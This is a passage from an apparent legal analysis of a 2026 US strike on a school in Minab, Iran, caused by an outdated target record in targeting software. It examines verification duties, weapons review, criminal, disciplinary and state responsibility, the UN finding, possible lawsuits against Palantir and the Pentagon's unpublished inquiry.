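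The editor who introduced Boothby's article defended the campaign as a whole, arguing that about 1,400 reported Iranian deaths after more than 15,000 American and Israeli strikes were a sign of great care. Those figures may be evidence about the targeting system in general, but they cannot show that anyone verified the school. Article 57 requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", which means each of them.

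### A recent record, a fleeting target and an unexplained score

The law is harder to apply when the record is newer, the time is shorter or the evidence is hidden.

Suppose an analyst confirmed a month ago that a building was a naval storehouse. If 1% of sites change use each year, as in the earlier model, about one in 1,200 month-old records would be outdated. At 5% a year, it would be about one in 240. Relying on such a record will usually be reasonable. But buildings can change use much faster in war than in peace, for instance when displaced families move into an empty depot. If a new image is already in the system and takes a minute to open, checking it is still feasible. The record's age must also be counted from the last check on the building's use.

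There is less time to check a target that a drone found minutes ago. If a launcher is preparing to fire, a second look at the video and a quick question to another crew may be all that is practicable, and an attack on that basis can be lawful even if it turns out to be a mistake. If the launcher is parked under a bridge with its crew asleep, more checking is possible because the drone can keep watching. A storehouse is not an urgent target just because a program has moved it to the top of the list. The proportionality rule is also more useful for a fleeting target than for a mislabelled school, since a crew that sees a launcher beside a playground knows that there are civilians to weigh.

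The screen might show a storehouse with a confidence score of 95% and no source. The US manual lets decision-makers rely on information from "other persons or means", so they can use a program's output. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it forbids attacks based on speculation. In a planned attack, an officer who cannot see where the score came from can send the entry back and ask. Approving it without asking would be very hard to defend, however high the score. In an emergency, an officer might reasonably trust a detector that testers had found accurate in similar conditions, much as a pilot trusts radar, but should not extend that trust to labels inherited from a database.

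### Does AI strain the rules?

Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that AI puts these rules under "structural strain" even when the software makes no error of its own. The duties to distinguish, verify and weigh harm all depend on somebody being able to question the information before an attack. People using targeting software have more decisions to make, less time for each, and conclusions already filtered and summarised for them. In their view, people used the delays that software removes to check facts and raise doubts.

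Their most serious concern is that the standard itself could shift. Lawyers work out what a hypothetical reasonable commander would do partly from what real commanders do. If every headquarters starts approving targets in 86 seconds, that speed may come to look reasonable. Software also makes it harder to reconstruct what a commander knew, which can make a careless decision look like an honest mistake.

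The opposing view is that the existing duty already covers the software. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog that the legal threshold remains the same, but that commanders must now verify the system's reliability as well as the target. Marta Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo argues that if the system received outdated data, the failure to configure it for recent data would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Bo assumed in March that such systems could already flag the age of data and prompt further checks, but Bloomberg later reported that Palantir helped to add such functions only after the strike. If Maven could not flag old data in February, the possible breach would be relying on it without a separate check.

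Existing law can also deal with automation bias. The 2023 manual lists measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red teams, as steps beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees, arguing that if a military knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows that certain measures reduce it, the law requires those measures as feasible precautions. On that reading, Skitka's finding that training reduced one kind of error is legally relevant, and so is the Pentagon's decision to stop paying red-team instructors.

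Article 57 makes no exception for targets proposed by software, so verification is already compulsory without a new rule. But the duty covers only what is "feasible". If a commander decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day, staff may not have time to check them all, and the commander can then plead a lack of time. The Protocol does not specify whether a shortage that the attacker created counts as an excuse. If it does count, an attacker could weaken the duty by planning more strikes. The US manual refers to the time and resources "reasonably available", which gives lawyers some basis for arguing that it should not.

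AI can also make the duty stricter. A manual search of public maps for 10,000 targets might have been impracticable in 1999, but a program can now do it overnight. When a check is that quick, a commander will struggle to argue that it was not feasible. The tribunal report on NATO's bombing already called for commanders to use the technical means available to identify targets properly.

### Does the software need a weapons review?

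Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. As a treaty rule, it does not bind the United States or Iran, though the Pentagon has long reviewed its weapons under its own directives. For the states that have joined the Protocol, including most US allies, the issue is whether target-recommendation software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

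An AI target-selection system is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, because it does no damage itself, but it could count as a means or method of warfare because it influences what weapons hit. An army that used to build each target file by hand and now approves entries from a ranked list has arguably adopted a new method, even if its missiles are the same. However, maps, radios and spreadsheets also influence targeting, and nobody expects a spreadsheet to undergo a weapons review. Völkerrechtsblog notes this debate without settling it, but points out that article 57 separately regulates the means and methods chosen for a particular attack, so a state that skips the review must still verify each target.

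The case for a review is strongest when the software is closely tied to the use of force. Maven can suggest a weapon for a target and pass on the order to strike, so it is much closer to a weapon system than a program that only summarises documents is. A cautious state would review both kinds of software, since a review costs little compared with buying the system.

A useful review would test whether users can see the source and date of each label, how often the software ranks protected places as targets, and what happens when a record is old. Reviewers would also have to repeat it after major changes, because test results for one language model may not hold for the next. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude in Maven within months.

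Passing a review would not make any particular attack lawful. A ranking program has many lawful uses, so reviewers would probably approve it with conditions. They would examine the software, not the hundreds of thousands of records it might later import, so even a thorough review of Maven could have missed the entry for the Minab school.

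## Who can be held responsible for a mistaken strike

The United States very probably breached its duty to verify the Minab target, but a breach by a state does not make any particular officer a criminal. A mistaken strike can lead to four kinds of responsibility, each with its own test.

| Kind | Who bears it | What the accuser must prove | Is carelessness enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to repair | The state | Its forces broke an international rule | Yes, where the rule is a duty of care |
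| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed with criminal intent | Not negligence; recklessness is disputed |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and did not try to stop or punish | For the commander, but not for the subordinates |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | The person had a duty and neglected it | Yes |

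### Reparation and discipline

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whoever in the chain made the mistake. The Minab families would not have to identify the officer who failed to check the school. The United States could not excuse itself on the grounds that one employee knew about the school and another planned the strike, because both worked for it. Kumar writes that a government that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

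The United States usually makes ex gratia payments instead, which admit no wrongdoing and are not meant to meet that standard. After the Belgrade bombing, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. No payment to the Minab families appears to be public.

Individuals can be punished under military law without proof of intent. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US forces, punishes dereliction of duty. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) quotes Joseph Orenstein, who wrote the March analysis in Just Security, calling article 92 a "more realistic vehicle for individual accountability" than international criminal law. Prosecutors would have to prove only that a legal duty existed and that somebody culpably neglected it. A plausible defendant would be an officer whose job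 was to confirm what each building was for but who confirmed only the coordinates, not an officer whose job was to measure aimpoints.

However, the code generally does not cover civilian analysts at the DIA or engineers at Palantir, though the DIA can reprimand or dismiss its own staff. Most offences also cannot be prosecuted after five years, so it is probably too late to prosecute anyone for neglecting the Minab record in 2019 or 2020.

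Past cases suggest that any penalties would be mild. In 2015 American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military concluded that some personnel had not complied with the rules of engagement, but Kumar writes that it imposed minimal discipline. The military also said the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. After the Belgrade strike, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. No disciplinary action over the Minab strike appears to be public.

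### Why intent is the main obstacle

A criminal case depends on what the officer who approved the storehouse as a target was thinking. An officer who knows that the building is now a school and orders the strike attacks civilians intentionally. One who knows there is a serious chance that the building has changed use, and orders the strike without checking, is reckless. An officer who never considers the possibility, when a careful colleague would have checked, is negligent. Only the intentional attack is clearly a war crime everywhere, even if the same number of children die in each case.

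The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, criminalises "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule requires both intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Rona, who worked on the statute's Elements of Crimes, says the drafters deliberately left out failure to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague to justify criminal punishment.

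The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in the Galić case, holding that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". Kumar also cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought a court could convict, for example, a person who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians, even if that person did not wish to kill them. The US military generally reads "willfully" as meaning deliberately, so an officer found guilty under the tribunal's approach could be acquitted under the American one. Kumar notes, however, that the American reading would not protect anyone from international prosecution.

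Writing for the Asser Institute in March, Marta Bo argued that gross carelessness can help prove intent or recklessness. Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. But a court usually has to infer what an officer was thinking from the officer's conduct. Recent images of Minab plainly showed a school, and verifying the target would have prevented the error. Bo concludes that it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended to attack civilians nor consciously accepted the risk of doing so.

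*AI, international law, and the Minab test* takes the opposing view. It agrees that the strike violated the law of armed conflict, but finds that intent is missing and that international criminal law does not recognise liability for negligence here, even when it is severe.

Bo's legal point still holds despite this reply, because Bo treats a gross failure to verify as evidence of a guilty state of mind, not as a substitute for one. The conclusion about Minab is harder to accept. Painted walls and a football pitch are evidence against an officer who looked at the 2018 image, but not against one who saw only a military label. The label also explains why the building was chosen without assuming that anyone wished to kill children. Recklessness is therefore the only serious basis for a war crimes charge.

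The best evidence of recklessness emerged in July, after Bo had written. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. If so, they were aware of a risk, which distinguishes recklessness from negligence. But it is unclear how specific that awareness must be. Suppose, using an earlier invented figure, that each entry on a list of 1,000 has a 0.7% chance of being a civilian site. The chance that the list includes at least one is 1 − 0.993^1000, or about 99.9%. A commander who approved the list could be almost certain that it contained a civilian site but have very little reason to suspect the school.

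A prosecutor would emphasise the 99.9% and a defence lawyer the 0.7%, but neither figure settles whether the commanders are criminally responsible. Anyone who runs a large air campaign can be nearly sure that it will hit some civilians by mistake, and if that were enough for guilt, every such campaign would be criminal. Cassese's test also requires the risk to be unjustifiable. This is the strongest part of the case against the commanders, because they could have removed much of the risk by leaving unchecked fixed sites off the first day's target list. The case still relies on anonymous accounts of what they were told and why they went ahead.

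### The UN finding

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the strike on a school in Minab and another the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission concluded that the Minab school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

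*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, March 2026) explains that an indiscriminate attack is normally one in which the attacker is indifferent to what it hits. A precision missile aimed at a chosen building does not obviously fit that description. According to Rona, the UN mission found the Minab attack indiscriminate because of a "reckless failure of target verification". That is plausible if commanders did not care whether their records were right, but harder to sustain if they wrongly believed that someone had checked them. Rona's article says the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

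"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires. The report is not legally binding, though prosecutors could eventually use its findings. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither disputes the evidence about the school in the statements AP quotes. The finding is unlikely to reflect bias towards Tehran, since the same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, including murder and torture.

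The mission urged both countries to compensate victims in full and prevent any repetition, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

### Which courts could hear a case?

The International Criminal Court can normally try crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its nationals. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute, so Rona concludes that the court lacks jurisdiction. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

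Under the International Criminal Court's statute, Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, including past ones, without becoming a member. Ukraine did this in 2014, a decade before it joined. But Iran has a strong reason not to, because it could not limit its declaration to American crimes. Prosecutors could also investigate Iranian officials for crimes in the period the declaration covered, potentially including the killings of protesters that the UN mission described.

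American courts have jurisdiction over American personnel. Kumar writes that the military usually charges its members under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder. Even Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, says applying those offences to targeting is like forcing "a square peg through a round hole".

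The federal War Crimes Act may offer another route. It covers violations of certain articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare, one of which requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that a school, especially in an Islamic republic, fits this description, and that failing to take adequate measures against mistakenly striking one is therefore a war crime under US law. This argument avoids much of the problem of intent, but the article does not mention schools, and judges might well read a requirement of intent into a law that allows the death penalty.

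The act allows that penalty when victims die, so there is no time limit for prosecution in such cases. Rona sees no prospect of an investigation under the present administration but notes that a later one could prosecute. A presidential pardon would prevent such a prosecution.

Courts in other countries may be able to act under universal jurisdiction, which lets a state try certain crimes regardless of who committed them or where. Rona warns that Americans involved in the strike could be prosecuted if they travel abroad. But a foreign prosecutor would have to prove the crime as that country defines it, probably without access to classified American records. Iran's own courts could claim jurisdiction because the attack happened on Iranian soil, but they would have no practical way to arrest the suspects.

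A claim between Iran and the United States would go to the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both states consent. Iran sued there after the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. Suing there would be much harder now, because the aviation treaties Iran relied on do not cover schools, and in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from a friendship treaty that Iran had also invoked.

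### Can a subordinate's mistake make a commander guilty?

Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so the "should have known" standard may not remove the need to prove intent. If every subordinate honestly believed that the school was a naval building, there may be no war crime for the commander to answer for.

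Rona argues that a commander "could certainly face prosecution" for policies they knew or should have known would lead to deadly violations. This is too confident as a statement about command responsibility in international law, because Rona also says it is "far from clear" that a failure to take precautions is an international crime. A prosecutor would probably do better to charge the commander directly with recklessly approving the attack.

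Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly dismissed "stupid" rules of engagement and called for "maximum lethality". Rona thinks those words could count against Hegseth if someone showed that they led to changes in the rules and that those changes led to the strike. No public evidence yet establishes either link. The sailor who launched the missile has a strong defence, because an order to hit a listed military site does not look unlawful.

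### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers use the term responsibility gap, or accountability gap, for cases in which something terrible happens and it is unclear who is responsible. The Prindle Institute (2026) applied the idea to Minab in March, in a scenario it labelled as speculation, where a program proposed the school because of faulty intelligence and people then failed to vet it properly. With so many small errors, it might be difficult to say who was responsible. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

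1. Many people contributed to the strike, and no single error was enough to cause it.
2. The software was opaque, so people who relied on it could not see why it put the school forward.
3. People are to blame only for what they knew or could reasonably have known.
4. Nobody involved had the required knowledge about the school.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

People can still be to blame for a mistake when many others contributed to it. If a pharmacist puts the wrong label on a bottle and a nurse skips the check that would have caught it, each is at fault, although neither error alone would have harmed the patient. But when more people are involved, it is harder to judge how much blame each deserves, and easier for each to blame someone else.

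Opacity matters more for investigators than for the people who planned the strike. Bo warns that systems whose reasoning is hard to trace could seriously hamper investigations into what went wrong, and suggests better logs of decisions. But people, not a model, apparently labeled the school as a military site, and relying on an unexplained output is also a human decision. An officer did not need to understand Maven's ranking to ask when somebody had last checked the building.

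The argument fails mainly on the question of knowledge. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 knew something about the school, and senior commanders reportedly knew that many records were old. Perhaps nobody knew both facts in February 2026. But the third premise also covers what people could reasonably have known, and a planner with a recent image or a map could have found the school. The argument therefore identifies a real gap in criminal law, where actual awareness is usually essential, but not in military discipline, where neglect is enough, or in state responsibility, which does not require that any one person knew everything.

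The people and organisations involved deserve very different degrees of blame, depending on what each knew and could do. The analyst probably deserves the least, having noticed the change and written it down, perhaps without the authority to edit the official database. Failing to follow it up was at most a minor fault, unless following up was part of the job. Punishing the analyst would also teach others that writing nothing is safest, since colleagues who never looked at the site left no note for investigators to find.

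The Defense Intelligence Agency bears more responsibility as an institution. Its analysts' observations did not reach the database it maintained, and staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. International criminal courts cannot try agencies, so this failure matters mainly for the state's duty to make reparations. Individual reviewers could face discipline if their task included checking the building's function. Managers could fairly reply that they had too few staff for the number of records, which shifts some of the blame to whoever set their budgets and priorities.

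Palantir's responsibility depends on what it promised and what it knew. A company that supplies a program for displaying a customer's records is not normally responsible for errors in those records. Palantir would have a weaker excuse if it knew that officers expected the program to detect outdated intelligence, knew that it would not, and failed to tell them. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected this of Maven, but no public evidence shows whether Palantir knew.

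The responsibility of the officer who approved the target depends largely on what the screen showed. An officer who saw a military label with no date, and had reason to think that others had checked it, made an understandable mistake. A dereliction charge is much more plausible if the officer dismissed a warning beside the entry. Orenstein insists that a person "must remain accountable at the point of approval". The principle is right, but blaming only the last person to approve a strike would excuse the people who gave that officer 86 seconds to decide.

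The senior commanders bear the most responsibility if the accounts of the bypassed warnings are true. Unlike junior officers, they could see the problem across the whole target list and had the power to remove unchecked sites, assign more reviewers or order fewer strikes.

Rona points out that diffused responsibility also causes mistakes, because people who expect to escape blame have less incentive to avoid errors. A military could reduce the problem before a war by naming one officer who must certify what each building is for and by giving that officer the time and authority to refuse.

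### Could the families sue Palantir?

Erfan reports that Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven and for spotting deficiencies in it. The first denial is reasonable, because the government wrote and maintained the records. The second is a claim about the product's purpose, best tested against the contract and the company's training materials. After the strike, Palantir added a function to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". In an American court, the families could not use this addition to prove that the earlier version was defective, but if Palantir denied that such a function was feasible, they could use it to show that it was.

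Victims of a mistaken strike would struggle to bring a case in US courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or in foreign countries. The act's exceptions don't cover contractors, but courts have given them similar protection.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded makers of military equipment from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that only the maker knew about. The duty to warn might be the families' strongest argument, since Palantir presumably knew more than its users about what Maven did not check. But the Pentagon could reply that it knew its own records were old.

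The closest precedent, *Koohi v. United States* (1992), is worse for the families. Relatives of passengers on the airliner shot down by the Vincennes sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system, and a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military targets with authorised force, even if it targets them by mistake. A court that followed *Koohi* could dismiss a case over Minab without deciding whether Maven had worked properly. *Hencely v. Fluor*, a more recent Supreme Court case on contractors' legal protection in war zones, involved a company accused of breaking the military's instructions, which no public evidence suggests Palantir did.

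The government could also ask a judge to keep Maven's design and logs out of the case as state secrets, leaving the families with little evidence. Foreigners can sue over some violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, but they would again face the problem of intent and would have to show a strong connection to conduct inside the United States. Such cases can succeed at trial. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three former prisoners of Abu Ghraib in Iraq, though the company appealed. That case concerned the abuse of people in custody, which fits existing law much more easily than a strike caused by an outdated entry in a target database.

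### The unpublished inquiry

The answers to most of these questions depend on evidence that the Pentagon holds. In March it opened an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, a fact-finding procedure that can recommend further action but does not itself convict anyone or compensate victims. According to members of Congress, a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept the report. Cohen reports that a US official told CNN the delay came from a need to examine the failures further.

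Nobody had ordered a full intelligence review by early July. One of CNN's sources said such a review would not have determined who was at fault but could have served as evidence. The source also said it could have run alongside the inquiry, though the official said it could not. There is a fair argument for keeping the DIA out of a case in which its own database was under suspicion, but investigators could have given the review to other analysts or treated the DIA's work as one piece of evidence among many.

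CNN's sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, a DIA review of the same kind had found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim. The finding leaked, the White House was furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source said senior leaders did not want a repeat. This would explain the missing review, but the evidence is the opinion of people who disagreed with the decision.

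Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the information to avoid the same mistake.

On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Admiral Cooper. The letter gave them until 20 July to provide the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for public release, a plan of specific corrective actions, and a briefing for Congress (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

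Public statements by senior officials had meanwhile become less clear. Cooper testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, a description that leaves out the wall and separate entrances. Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been to blame, but doubted that a conclusive report was possible and suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated.

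The Pentagon did not publish the report by the senators' deadline. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, the report had been nearly finished for months by October, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would be withheld until after the midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the report still appears to be unpublished. A letter from minority senators cannot force the Pentagon to hand it over, but a congressional committee can subpoena it, and Congress can make part of the Pentagon's budget conditional on its release.
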